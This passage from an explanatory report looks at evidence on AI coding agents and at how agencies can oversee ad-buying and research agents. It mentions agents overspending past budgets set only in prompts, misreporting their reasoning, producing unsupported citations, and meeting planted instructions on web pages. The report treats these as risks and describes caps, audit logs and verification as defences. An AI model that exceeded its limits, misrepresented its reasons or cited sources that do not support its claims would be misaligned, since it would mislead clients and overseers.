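### Changes merged

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on merged changes. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within twelve months. The study compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and accounts for company-wide trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

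The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of the increase may have had other causes. Using stricter controls for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose only about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

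The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. He and colleagues also tried two methods that compare each new user only with people who had not yet started. These gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 42% from the simplest version of the main method. The researchers argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

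The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain. The company set no limits on AI spending, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is little compared with a developer's salary, but it leaves out the time spent reviewing the changes.

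Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, an agency that maintains a client's ten-year-old website should not plan on a 44% gain.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were released during the study period, but the records do not include which model each developer used. The study period ended before Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were released.

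### Software released and used

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gains from AI coding tools in output ranging from lines of code to releases. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many teams store code and review changes. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a developer today who appears not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

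| Weekly output | Effect of agents that work alongside a developer | Combined estimate for autocomplete and all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +20% | 1.3 times |

The combined column shows the study's headline result, a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. It adds together separate estimates for different groups of people, including developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022. The middle column is more relevant to a team that already has autocomplete. In that column, releases rose by 20% on average, but by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code and by almost nothing among those who adopted Codex. The two groups may have differed before they chose a tool, so this does not show that Claude Code is better.

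Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, extra code could not replace human effort at all.) If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

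(θ/A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the earlier stage's output. Suppose θ is one half. Doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The model leaves out one obvious response, which is to move people from writing code to checking it.

The fourth measure shows no gain so far. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. Neither explanation applies directly to an agency whose client already has customers. A client such as a hotel would learn more from comparing its bookings before and after a change than from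 any of these studies.

The developers in this study adopted agents in 2025, when the leading models were Opus 4 through 4.5 and GPT-5 through 5.2. The gain in commits among early Claude Code users rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, so newer models may well have increased output further. The study covers only public repositories, so it leaves out most client work.

### How review becomes the bottleneck

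Extra code can pile up before release when review time doesn't grow with it. Suppose a team submits 40 changes a week and has 20 hours to review them, or half an hour each. After adopting agents, it submits 80 changes a week but still has only 20 hours for review.

If each review still takes half an hour, the team can check 40 changes a week, and the queue grows by 40 a week. After four weeks, 160 changes are waiting, which is another month of review work. The team could instead spend 15 minutes on each change, or merge half of them without a person reading them. Either would increase the number of merged changes but reduce human review.

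Poor changes make the problem worse because reviewers also spend time on the changes they reject. Suppose reviewers can check 40 changes a week and used to accept 36 of them, but accept only half of the agents' changes. If agents now write everything and each review still takes half an hour, the team merges 20 changes a week instead of 36, even though it writes twice as much code.

The company that He and colleagues studied responded in all of these ways to some extent. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to 1.5 times theirs, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review tools covered 84%, up from about 19%. By the end, about nine times as many pull requests had no human review as at the start.

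Review also became slower. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month.

### Why maintainers reject agents' changes

Coding agents send pull requests to public projects, where the maintainers, who run the projects, may not have asked for the work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests by five agents and found that maintainers merged 71%. Codex submitted almost two-thirds of the pull requests and had a merge rate of 83%, compared with 51% for the other four agents together. The study names the agents but not their model versions, and its data come from a collection that other researchers described in 2025.

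Results also depended on the task. Maintainers merged 84% of changes to documentation but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make software run faster. A reviewer can check a corrected sentence by reading it, but may need to measure a fix for a slow page under realistic traffic.

Ehsani and colleagues then read 600 rejected pull requests and recorded the main reason for each.

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests |
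|---|---|
| No meaningful human response | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed automated checks | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect code | 19 |
| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

The largest group of rejected submissions failed because nobody engaged with them, so these rejections are weak evidence of the code's quality. Duplicates are a coordination problem. Starting an agent on a task that someone else has already begun takes little effort, and a team can avoid this by assigning each task before any agent starts.

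Other studies give different figures for the share of rejections caused by bad code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes only 4.4% of 92 rejections to technical shortcomings, while *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) finds visible faults by the agent in 35.7% of 353 and could not determine the reason for another third. No single percentage is very reliable, because the studies define their categories differently and researchers have to guess the reason when a maintainer closes a pull request without comment.

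Bug fixes can also fail because of problems with the agent or its provider. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counts 23 such failures, including one where Copilot had reached its request limit.

Maintainers seem to accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two comparisons that found this, one within popular repositories and one between Claude Code's pull requests and others by the same developers in the same projects. Size may be part of the reason. In the sample that *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined, every pull request that maintainers rejected for being too large came from an agent. An agency can ask its agents for smaller changes, in which reviewers will find faults more easily.

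### Defects, security flaws and upkeep

A merged change may still be faulty, especially when reviewers have less time, so he and colleagues looked for problems after merging. If more bad code had got through, developers should have had to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature.

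These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they might not show slower damage. A team might work around a fault without undoing the change that caused it, or discover it after six months. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of the extra fixes may have cleared old faults that nobody had time for, and others may have repaired new AI-written code, but the company's records don't show how many did each.

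The strongest evidence against code that agents write alone concerns security. Baumann and colleagues scanned projects before and after each commit with Semgrep, a program that looks for dangerous patterns in code. Vibe-coded commits, in which agents wrote the code alone, added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it all. Some of the warnings were about code that could allow SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a booking form.

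The nearly fourfold gap between vibe-coded and human code may be overstated. The rate for all commits together was only 0.13, so vibe-coded commits supplied just a few per cent of the lines. Bulk additions such as copied libraries, which contain many lines and few warnings, may have lowered the human rate. A warning is also not proof of a flaw. Even so, a scan like this takes little human time, and an agency can require one before publishing any code that handles customers' data.

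The effect on maintenance is harder to measure because it appears later. Research cited by He and colleagues found more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) in AI-generated code, and more frequent rewriting of code by agents. Another study they cite found that open-source projects using the AI code editor Cursor sped up for a while but became more complex in the long run. However, in a controlled experiment they also cite, developers had no more difficulty extending code that others had written with AI's help. These findings may all be correct for the work each study examined, since writing code with AI's help differs from having an agent write it alone.

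Duplicated code could add to the cost of upkeep. An agent that misses an existing function for calculating room prices may write a second one, and a developer who later changes the tax rate may update only one. Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues measured this. Who pays for upkeep matters to an agency on a fixed fee, because the savings come during the build and the repairs may fall under next year's maintenance contract.

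### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

The rewrite of Bun in the programming language Rust is among the strongest cases for coding agents. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

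In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Fable 5 in Claude Code to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust, which took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimated that a small team would need a full year to do it by hand.

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust. Claude wrote the results up as a guide for the other agents.
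2. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
3. The first full run went wrong within about two minutes, because agents sharing one copy of the code issued commands that hid or discarded each other's work. Sumner banned those commands and divided 64 agents among four copies.
4. One agent translated each file. Two more, which had not seen the first agent's reasoning, looked for reasons why the new code was wrong, and another applied the corrections.
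5. At first nothing worked. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days and clearing the compiler's errors another 12 hours. Agents then worked through the tests until the new version passed.

The reviewing agents caught serious faults. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

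The rewrite added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to review in the ordinary way. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need more than 2,000 hours, about a working year. Sumner instead spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it rather than correcting the code by hand.

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found evidence in July that the new version was already in wide use. The copy of Claude Code on his computer contained the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. This suggests that Anthropic trusted the rewrite enough to ship it to customers, but it does not show how many faults remain. Anthropic sells the model, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so it benefits from the story. One published success is also weak evidence of how often such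 projects fail.

### What most client projects lack

Sumner could check the result because the old version of Bun already defined the correct behavior. An agent unsure how a command should work could look at the Zig code. Bun's tests also made about a million separate checks, and they worked on either version because they were written in TypeScript. A new booking system has no old version to copy. Its brief may allow guests to cancel "at short notice" without specifying how short, and an agent can write both the code and the tests around the same wrong guess.

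Rust's compiler gave the agents another check that did not depend on their judgment. It could reject code with certain memory errors, but no compiler can detect an unfair cancellation policy or an amateurish-looking page in a web agency's work.

Sumner also knew the software unusually well because he had written the first version of Bun himself. He had started that version with a line-by-line translation of another program, so he knew how such a job could go wrong. An agency often inherits a website from another supplier, with few tests and nobody left who can explain it. The rewrite also began as a week-long trial that Sumner could have abandoned if it failed, whereas an agency usually has to meet a client's deadline.

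Some client work comes closer to these conditions, such as moving an online shop to a new framework without changing what it does. The agency can record how the old shop responds to several hundred orders, including refunds, discounts and failed payments, then run the same orders through the new version on staging and investigate every difference. Recording the old responses takes time before any agent writes code, and the agency should include that time in the price. If the client also wants a redesigned checkout, the agency should do that as a separate job, because the new checkout can't be tested against the old shop.

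## What can an agent safely do with a client's advertising account?

An agent can safely read a client's advertising account, report on it and prepare changes for a person to approve. It can also make small changes alone if the advertising platform caps what it can spend. Letting it decide that a campaign has failed is riskier, because the latest sales figures are incomplete and often too small to judge by. Few, if any, public controlled tests show whether agents improve campaign results.

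### Reading, recommending and changing

Suppose an account manager asks an agent which clients spent over 20% more than planned yesterday. The agent only has to read account data to answer. If it suggests pausing two groups of advertisements, it is recommending a change, and the spending continues until somebody acts. If the manager replies "pause them" and the agent does so, it has changed the client's account. Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads* describes much the same conversation as daily routine for a growing number of advertising specialists. Its author owns Optmyzr, which sells a connector for this kind of work.

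*MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) lists official MCP servers from Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X. The servers differ in what they allow an agent to read and change. Google describes its server as giving "read-only access to live account data", and in September it had three tools, for listing accounts, running queries and describing the available data. A new version on 2 November added four tools that can write, according to *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* (Rijo, 2026). They cover assets, such as an advertisement's headlines and images, and labels, which staff use to sort campaigns.

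Google switched the new tools on by default while its guide still called the server read-only. Its sample set-up fetches the server from a public code repository without specifying a version, so an agency that copied this set-up could have received the new tools without choosing them. An agency that wants an agent only to read should sign it in as a user with read-only access to the account, because that limit applies whatever tools a later version adds.

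Connectors from other companies already do more. The table shows what several routes into an account let an agent change.

| Route into the account | Changes it allows |
|---|---|
| Google's MCP server | Assets and labels, but not budgets |
| Ads Advisor, Google's assistant inside Google Ads | Minor changes |
| X's MCP server | Ten of its 23 tools write, but new campaigns start paused |
| Windsor.ai's connector to Google | Pausing, budgets, bid strategies and new campaigns |
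| Windsor.ai's connector to Meta | Pausing, budgets, new campaigns and new advertisements |

The last two rows come from the company's press release, *Windsor.ai Expands Cross-Channel Ad Campaign Execution Capabilities to Claude, ChatGPT, and Copilot* (2026). Meta is also adding agents to its own product. It bought Manus, whose agent scored highest on the first Remote Labor Index, and began building Manus's tools into its ad manager, according to Digiday's *As holdcos sour on The Trade Desk, Stagwell goes all in*.

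A Search Engine Journal article describes an assistant inside the platform as safe because it can use only existing buttons and its changes appear in the account's change log. This offers only partial protection, since people can also ruin a campaign with those buttons. An outside agent usually accesses the account with a token, a credential separate from the advertiser's login. TechRadar's *Where should AI agents stop and human judgement begin?* explains that the agency can limit a token to certain actions and revoke it immediately. However, anyone who holds the token has all the access it covers.

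### From the brief to the report

A campaign starts with a brief, and mistakes in it affect everything the agent does afterwards. A hotel that asks for "more bookings" has not said how much it will pay for one, or whether cancelled bookings count. An agent can read past campaigns and point out such gaps. Digiday reports that KSM Media has built a "librarian" agent, which employees and other agents can consult for the agency's knowledge of its clients. Nothing in the client's account changes at this stage, so correcting a bad suggestion takes a person only the time to read it.

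The next choice is the audience. Since April 2026, Google has let advertisers exclude their existing customers from Performance Max, its most automated type of campaign. An agent can propose the exclusion, but if the client's customer list is out of date, the client will still pay to reach existing customers who are missing from it. Another agency, Huge, tests ideas on "digital twins", which are simulated customers modelled on real behaviour. These tests can screen out bad ideas before real customers see them, but they cannot prove that real customers would respond well to an idea.

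An agent can also safely draft the creative, meaning the words and pictures of the advertisements, as long as the drafts stay outside the account. Google's new asset tools, however, let an agent add material to the account. Google has therefore kept agents away from budgets but given them some influence over what customers see, which can harm a client without raising its advertising spending.

X's server lets an agent build a whole campaign but keeps it paused until a person activates it, according to Rijo's *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (2026). The agent saves hours of form-filling, and the pause lets a person see the dates, countries and budget before any money is spent. Windsor.ai mentions no similar pause in its announcement, so an agency using its connector should test with a tiny budget whether new campaigns go live at once.

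Bids and budgets carry the most direct financial risk. A TechRadar contributor who runs marketing at the advertising company PropellerAds gives the example of telling an agent to raise bids by 15% on the three best campaigns. That is a modest change if made once, but if the agent repeats it every morning, the bids double in five days. The total increase therefore needs a limit, as well as each change.

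Reporting, again, mainly involves reading data, and it is the easiest stage to delegate. The agency can check each figure by asking for the query behind it and rerunning it. Explanations of the figures need more care. Jeff Eisenfeld of the agency Media by Mother warns in AdExchanger's *Meta’s Slop Problem; What’s A Media Buyer To Do?* that a sudden jump in sales may mean that an advertisement worked or that the measurement system broke. An agent that made the last change also has no independent way to judge it. At an industry meeting in May, one group's spokesperson concluded that "An agent shouldn't evaluate its own work", according to Digiday's *Accountability in adland’s agentic era?*.

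### Sales that arrive late

Newman (2026) lists confident mistakes, noisy alerts and conversion lag among the difficulties of building an agent that people can trust with paid advertising, in *Building an AI agent for ad management*. Conversion lag is the delay between a click on an ad and the resulting sale appearing in the reports. Someone may click on Monday and buy on Thursday. The platform charges for the click at once, so Monday's cost is nearly complete before the sales from Monday's clicks are.

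Suppose a campaign spends $1,000 a day and brings in 20 sales, so each sale costs $50. The client earns $80 on a sale before paying for advertising, which leaves a profit of $30. Only 8 of the 20 sales appear within a day, so the next morning the agent divides $1,000 by 8 and gets a cost of $125 a sale. It pauses the campaign because that is more than the $80 the client earns. The arithmetic is right, but the client loses $600 in profit for each day the campaign stays off.

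A longer reporting window reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose the reports include 40% of a day's sales after one day, 55% after two, then 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and all of them after seven days. A report on the past seven days would show 106 of the 140 sales, at an apparent cost of $66 each.

The same delay distorts the results of the agent's own changes. If the agent doubled the budget yesterday and sales doubled, the seven-day cost would appear to rise from $66 to $70 because more of the spending would be recent. If it halved the budget instead, the cost would appear to fall to about $64. The true cost is $50 throughout. An agent that trusts this report will conclude that cutting the budget lowers the cost, and it may keep reducing a profitable campaign's budget a little every day.

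One remedy is to compare each day with earlier days at the same age. If 40% of sales usually appear within a day, 8 reported sales suggest about 20 in the end, which brings the estimated cost per sale back to $50. But with only 8 sales, the true cost per sale could plausibly be anywhere from $25 to $116, even if the 40% is exactly right. The correction removes the bias, but the agent still shouldn't pause the campaign based on one day's figures.

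### Bad luck that looks like a bad campaign

Chance would mislead an agent even if every sale appeared instantly. In a second invented example, an agency runs 50 healthy campaigns for small clients, and each averages 4 sales per period. The agent pauses any campaign with 1 sale or none. If sales arrive independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of such a poor result as

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4) ≈ 0.092.

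The agent would pause 4 or 5 of the 50 campaigns in a single period, although nothing was wrong with any of them. Over four periods, it would pause about 16 at least once. Real sales tend to cluster around weekends, paydays and promotions, so very low counts are more common than this formula predicts.

The rule also misses real problems. If a campaign's average falls from 4 sales to 2, the agent will pause it only about 41% of the time, and if the average falls to 1, about 74% of the time. If 5 of the 50 campaigns have fallen to an average of 1 sale and the other 45 are healthy, the agent will pause about 4 broken campaigns and about 4 healthy ones. Only about half of its alerts would then be right, and staff will soon stop reading them carefully.

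If the agent instead waited for four periods of data and paused campaigns with 8 sales or fewer in total, it would wrongly pause only about 1 healthy campaign in 50 and catch 98% of those whose average had fallen to 1 sale per period. However, the client would spend money on the broken campaigns for three more periods.

Search Engine Journal's *How Do I Keep Control As Platforms Automate My Account?*, by a Microsoft Advertising employee, recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before acting on reports from automated campaigns. A campaign that spends $1,000 a day would spend $30,000 in that time. The wait makes sense for judging how well a campaign sells, but not for catching a broken order page or a budget with an extra zero. An agent can detect those problems within hours by testing the page and comparing spending with the plan, because neither check depends on sales that arrive later.

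### When the platform is also adjusting the campaign

An agent usually shares control of a campaign with the platform's optimiser, which decides how much to bid for each chance to show an advertisement, based on the advertiser's goal, such as a target cost per sale. More than 1 million advertisers have adopted Google's Performance Max, and Meta's automated system, Advantage+, accounts for 35% of US retail advertising spending on Meta, according to Search Engine Journal's *Why Your AI Ad Strategy Is Only As Good As Your Data*.

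Suppose the agent reads the misleading $125 and lowers the target cost. The optimiser bids less, the advertisement appears less often, and sales fall. The next morning, the agent reads a lower sales figure and lowers the target again. Each program's response is reasonable given its figures, but some of those figures reflect the other program's last change. If an agent cuts a $1,000 budget by 20% on three successive mornings, the budget falls to $512 before all the sales from the first day have been reported.

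Giving the optimiser and the agent different jobs is safer. The optimiser can set individual bids because it acts at every auction, which an outside agent cannot do. The agent can watch for broken links, missing sales data and unusual spending. It should propose a new target or budget only after most of the sales from the last change have been recorded. The agency should also log and date each change, so that nobody mistakes the optimiser's adjustment to it for a shift in demand.

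The two programs may also serve different interests. A platform earns money when advertisers spend, and its optimiser pursues the advertiser's goal as the platform measures it. Jennifer Flanagan of the agency Adtaxi told Search Engine Journal that such systems may favour the platform's metrics over the health of the client's business. MediaPost's *Programmatic Is NOT Agentic* (2026) questions whether platforms that take more than 70% of the money in a transaction can act as the advertiser's agent.

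The measure matters when, for example, a regular guest searches for a hotel by name, clicks its advertisement and books a room. The platform can count the booking as a success, although the guest would probably have come anyway. Colleen DeCourcy, chief marketing officer of the audio company Sonos, told the May meeting that automated advertising is very good at getting credit for people who were already coming to a brand.

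An agency's agent that reads the same platform reports doesn't correct this, and may move more of the budget towards customers the hotel already had. To act for the client, the agent needs a goal based on profit and the hotel's own booking records, including cancellations and returning guests. The agency's interest can also differ from the client's. If its fee is a percentage of spending, a recommendation to spend less costs the agency money, whether a person or an agent makes it.

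### What agencies allow

Most of the industry still keeps agents under close direction. In a 2026 study by IAB Europe, a trade body, 36 of the 47 respondents who answered a question on autonomy had no agent system in everyday use or had one that people directed or planned alongside, according to Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it*. The sample is small, but StackAdapt, which sells advertising software, similarly found in a survey that marketers' comfort with AI fell from 90% when it made suggestions to 50% when it acted autonomously (Rijo, 2026, *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*).

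Rise, an agency in the Quad group, has run a live test of media-buying agents with an unnamed supermarket client since June 2026, according to Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*. Rise uses an audit log from PubMatic, a company that sells advertising space for publishers. The log records the time and details of every change and how the agent made it, and staff use it to see when an agent goes outside the limits they set.

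Klaudia Smykowska, a group director at Rise, says she can also ask why the agent made a change and what reasoning it drew from the brief. A time-stamped log entry showing that a bid rose from $2 to $3 is evidence of what happened, but a model's explanation of the change may be plausible without being the real cause, so it deserves less trust. The log records changes only after they happen, so it can help the supermarket reconstruct an overspend but cannot by itself prevent one.

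Dept is building decision logs and quality reports that its staff can read easily. Its head of technology, Jonathan Whiteside, says every piece of work has an accountable person, who cannot blame the AI for an error. Brainlabs tracks how its teams use and develop agents, though Digiday gives no details of how it checks changes to clients' campaigns. PMG writes its preferred steps into "skills", saved documents or sequences for an agent to follow. Skills can make an agent more consistent, but they are still instructions, so PMG would need separate permission controls to stop an agent that departed from them.

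WPP Media has taken the firmest public position, which is that people should be involved in every task and no task should be fully autonomous. *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media said this on a panel hosted by Index Exchange, another company that sells advertising space for publishers. Index Exchange published a recap on 13 November 2026. Harden described one agent building a campaign, a second checking it against the rules, and a person who understands the campaign's objectives giving final approval.

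Brinsa, who runs an AI advisory business, asks whether the campaign could go live before that person approves it. If it could, the approval is only a company policy. WPP's separate announcement of a video-buying agent is more specific. A person must explicitly agree to financial commitments and activation, according to Digiday's *‘Humans at the helm, agents in the loop’*. WPP expects to move these thresholds as tests show where agents decide better than people, so the rule may not be permanent.

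Other agencies on the panel were also starting with low-risk work. Soren Godfrey of Omnicom said that the most sophisticated buyers experiment with automating routine steps and finding advertising space, where the risk is low and they can learn a lot. Jen Scheel of dentsu described a pilot on active campaigns that included campaign setup. The agencies gave these accounts of their own work on a supplier's stage, and dentsu is also a partner of Index Exchange.

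### Results without a fair comparison

Scheel's pilot reportedly improved the cost per booking by about 40%. According to Brinsa, the recap omits the client, the platform, the number of campaigns and what the team compared them with. The recap also quotes Scheel as saying the team could work 40% faster, without explaining how the two figures relate. The improvement might have come from the agent, a seasonal rise in demand or a better offer from the client.

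Hyundai tested bidding agents with the AI company Chalice, and the average price of showing an online video advertisement 1,000 times fell by 67%, according to Digiday's *Agencies look to AI agents for edge*. The cost per valuable action, such as a visit to a dealership, fell by 20%. If both figures cover the same advertisements, each showing produced about 59% fewer valuable actions than before. Hyundai would still have gained, but by much less than the 67% suggests. Hyundai and Chalice supplied the results, and the article mentions no control group.

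Several other figures measure activity or come from sellers. Buyers have run over 120 fully agentic campaigns on PubMatic's system since January, according to AdExchanger's *PubMatic Is All In On Agentic Buys*, but that count does not show how they performed. TechRadar's contributor says that giving an agent detailed goals and context can improve conversion performance by over 100%, but does not describe the tests. Meta credits its Advantage+ creative features with an average 22% rise in return on ad spending, but those features are part of Meta's own optimiser, so the figure would not show what an agency's agent adds.

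Many buyers are not measuring the outcome clients care about. Of the 29 IAB Europe respondents who answered a question on how they evaluate AI tools, 69% chose operational efficiency and only 21% chose better audience quality or targeting. Five did not formally measure results. Tyler DeNicola of DIRECTV Advertising told the Index Exchange panel that the field is still too new for clear results, and the evidence supports his view better than it supports any of the large percentages. WPP does not plan to publish findings from its own tests until early 2027.

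An agency can run a better test itself by randomly assigning half of a set of similar campaigns to the agent and leaving the rest with staff, using the same budgets and offers. It should count sales from the clients' records and allow time for late sales to appear. The agent's cost should include the time staff spend checking and correcting its work, as well as the token costs discussed earlier.

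The test would need roughly 1,600 sales in each half to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in sales, assuming sales arrive independently. With 25 campaigns in each half and 4 sales per campaign per period, that would take about 16 periods. A small agency probably can't measure a 10% gain before the model or the market changes, although it could find out fairly quickly whether the agent saves time.

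### Wrong claims, odd pictures and bad placements

A campaign can meet its sales target and still embarrass the client. AdExchanger reports that Meta ran an advertisement for the outdoor retailer REI that showed a bicycle with two handlebars, and one for a women's networking group that centred on a man. In other cases, AI tools altered the products in the advertisements. A Meta spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which make advertisers responsible for reviewing what the AI produces.

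An image that alters the product is worse than an ugly one, because a customer may order something the client doesn't sell. Written claims can mislead customers too. An agent might shorten "free cancellation on flexible rates" to "free cancellation" because the shorter line fits the space and attracts more clicks. The ad would look successful in the reports until guests on non-flexible rates asked for refunds. Meta's position means that an agency cannot rely on the platform to catch such claims.

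Google and Microsoft let advertisers exclude terms from their advertisements. Google also accepts constraints on the message, a feature Microsoft was still piloting in September. Advertisers can also fix chosen headlines in place. These controls help keep an advertisement on brand, but excluding words doesn't establish whether the remaining claims are true. To guard against false claims, the agency could give the agent a list of claims the client has approved, each with a source and an expiry date, and have software reject any price or offer that isn't on the list.

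Generated text also has to make sense wherever the platform shows it. Search Engine Journal's Microsoft columnist describes a headline, "Custom Builds", that appeared on advertisements for both gaming computers and motorcycles. It was accurate for both, but on its own it did not tell customers what was for sale. A reviewer should therefore see the assembled advertisement, with its picture and the page it leads to, not just a spreadsheet of approved phrases.

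Choosing placements, the sites or videos beside which advertisements appear, is a more promising job for an agent. Butler/Till has worked with DoubleVerify, which checks the quality of advertising space, on agents that automatically steer campaigns away from low-quality space. Blocking one bad site costs little and is easy to reverse. But a rule that blocks every page containing "attack" might also exclude sports reports and medical advice, so staff should review broad exclusions before the agent applies them.

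### A cap the agent cannot raise

Writing "Spend no more than $1,000 a day" in a prompt does not enforce the limit. The agent may lose the instruction during a long run, apply it to each campaign instead of the whole account, or miscalculate. Digiday's *The case against AI agents for programmatic ad buying* warns that a misplaced decimal point could be financially catastrophic. Brinsa calls the prompt instruction a request, whereas "a spending cap in the platform that executes the buy is a control."

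Suppose the agent enters a daily budget of $10,000 instead of $1,000 on Friday evening, and nobody notices for two and a half days. If the platform spends the full amount, the client pays $25,000 instead of $2,500. A cap of $1,200 a day on the whole account would limit the total to $3,000, which is $500 more than planned.

The spending cap must be somewhere the agent can't change it. Windsor.ai's connector can adjust campaign budgets on Google and Meta, so a campaign budget alone doesn't restrain an agent that uses the connector. The agency needs to set a limit at a higher level, such as the account or the payment method, and give the agent a token without access to that setting. If the platform offers no suitable limit, the agency can have the connector reject any change that would take the total above the agreed amount. It should then test the limit by asking the agent to exceed it.

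A cap limits how much an agent can spend, but the agent can still waste the permitted amount or switch off a campaign that earns money. In the conversion-lag example, the pause cost $600 a day without breaking any spending limit. The connector can therefore also limit how many campaigns an agent pauses in a day, and refuse to pause one for poor sales until late sales have had time to arrive. Even a well-chosen cap can stop a good campaign on its busiest day, so the client needs to know who can raise the cap at the weekend.

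## Can a research agent's report go to a client unchecked?

A research agent's report should not go to a client unchecked if the client will act on it. Agents now usually cite real pages on the right subject, but those pages often don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Some unsupported claims may still be true, but the client can't tell which ones.

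### From a question to a cited report

Suppose a hotel asks its agency whether to cut its weekday prices, and an employee gives the question to a research agent. Whether the agent does the whole job itself or divides it among sub-agents, the steps are much the same, and errors can enter at each one. Several of the errors below come from *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues errors found in agents' step-by-step records.

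1. The agent splits the question into parts, such as rivals' prices, local demand and guest reviews. If it leaves out new hotels under construction, it may never search for them.
2. It searches the web and gets back titles, addresses and short extracts. It may rely on the extracts without opening the pages, or stop before it has enough evidence.
3. It reads the pages it chose. A rival's booking site may block automated visitors, or show prices only after a guest picks dates. Pages can also contain planted instructions, which a later section covers.
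4. It takes notes. "From $140 midweek in January" may become "$140".
5. It writes the report. It may ignore a conflict between two sources, fill a gap from the model's memory, or drift away from the client's question.
6. It attaches citations, and may link a correct price to the wrong page.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. They compare the way information moves through these systems to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on. Sub-agents that condensed one page at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, only 3.8% of extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62% of sampled sentences in summaries of several pages. These mistakes include missing citations as well as invented facts.

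In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the lead agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of the final errors were claims not supported by the material the sub-agent or lead agent had been given, and most of the rest were citation faults. Hirsch and colleagues then gave the lead agent extracts from the original pages instead of its sub-agents' notes. On a larger set of 50 tasks, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors are about four percentage points, so chance may explain some of the gain, but an agency that controls the harness can easily make the same change.

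### Five faults and how to find them

A report can mislead the hotel in several ways, and each needs a different check.

| Fault | Example | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
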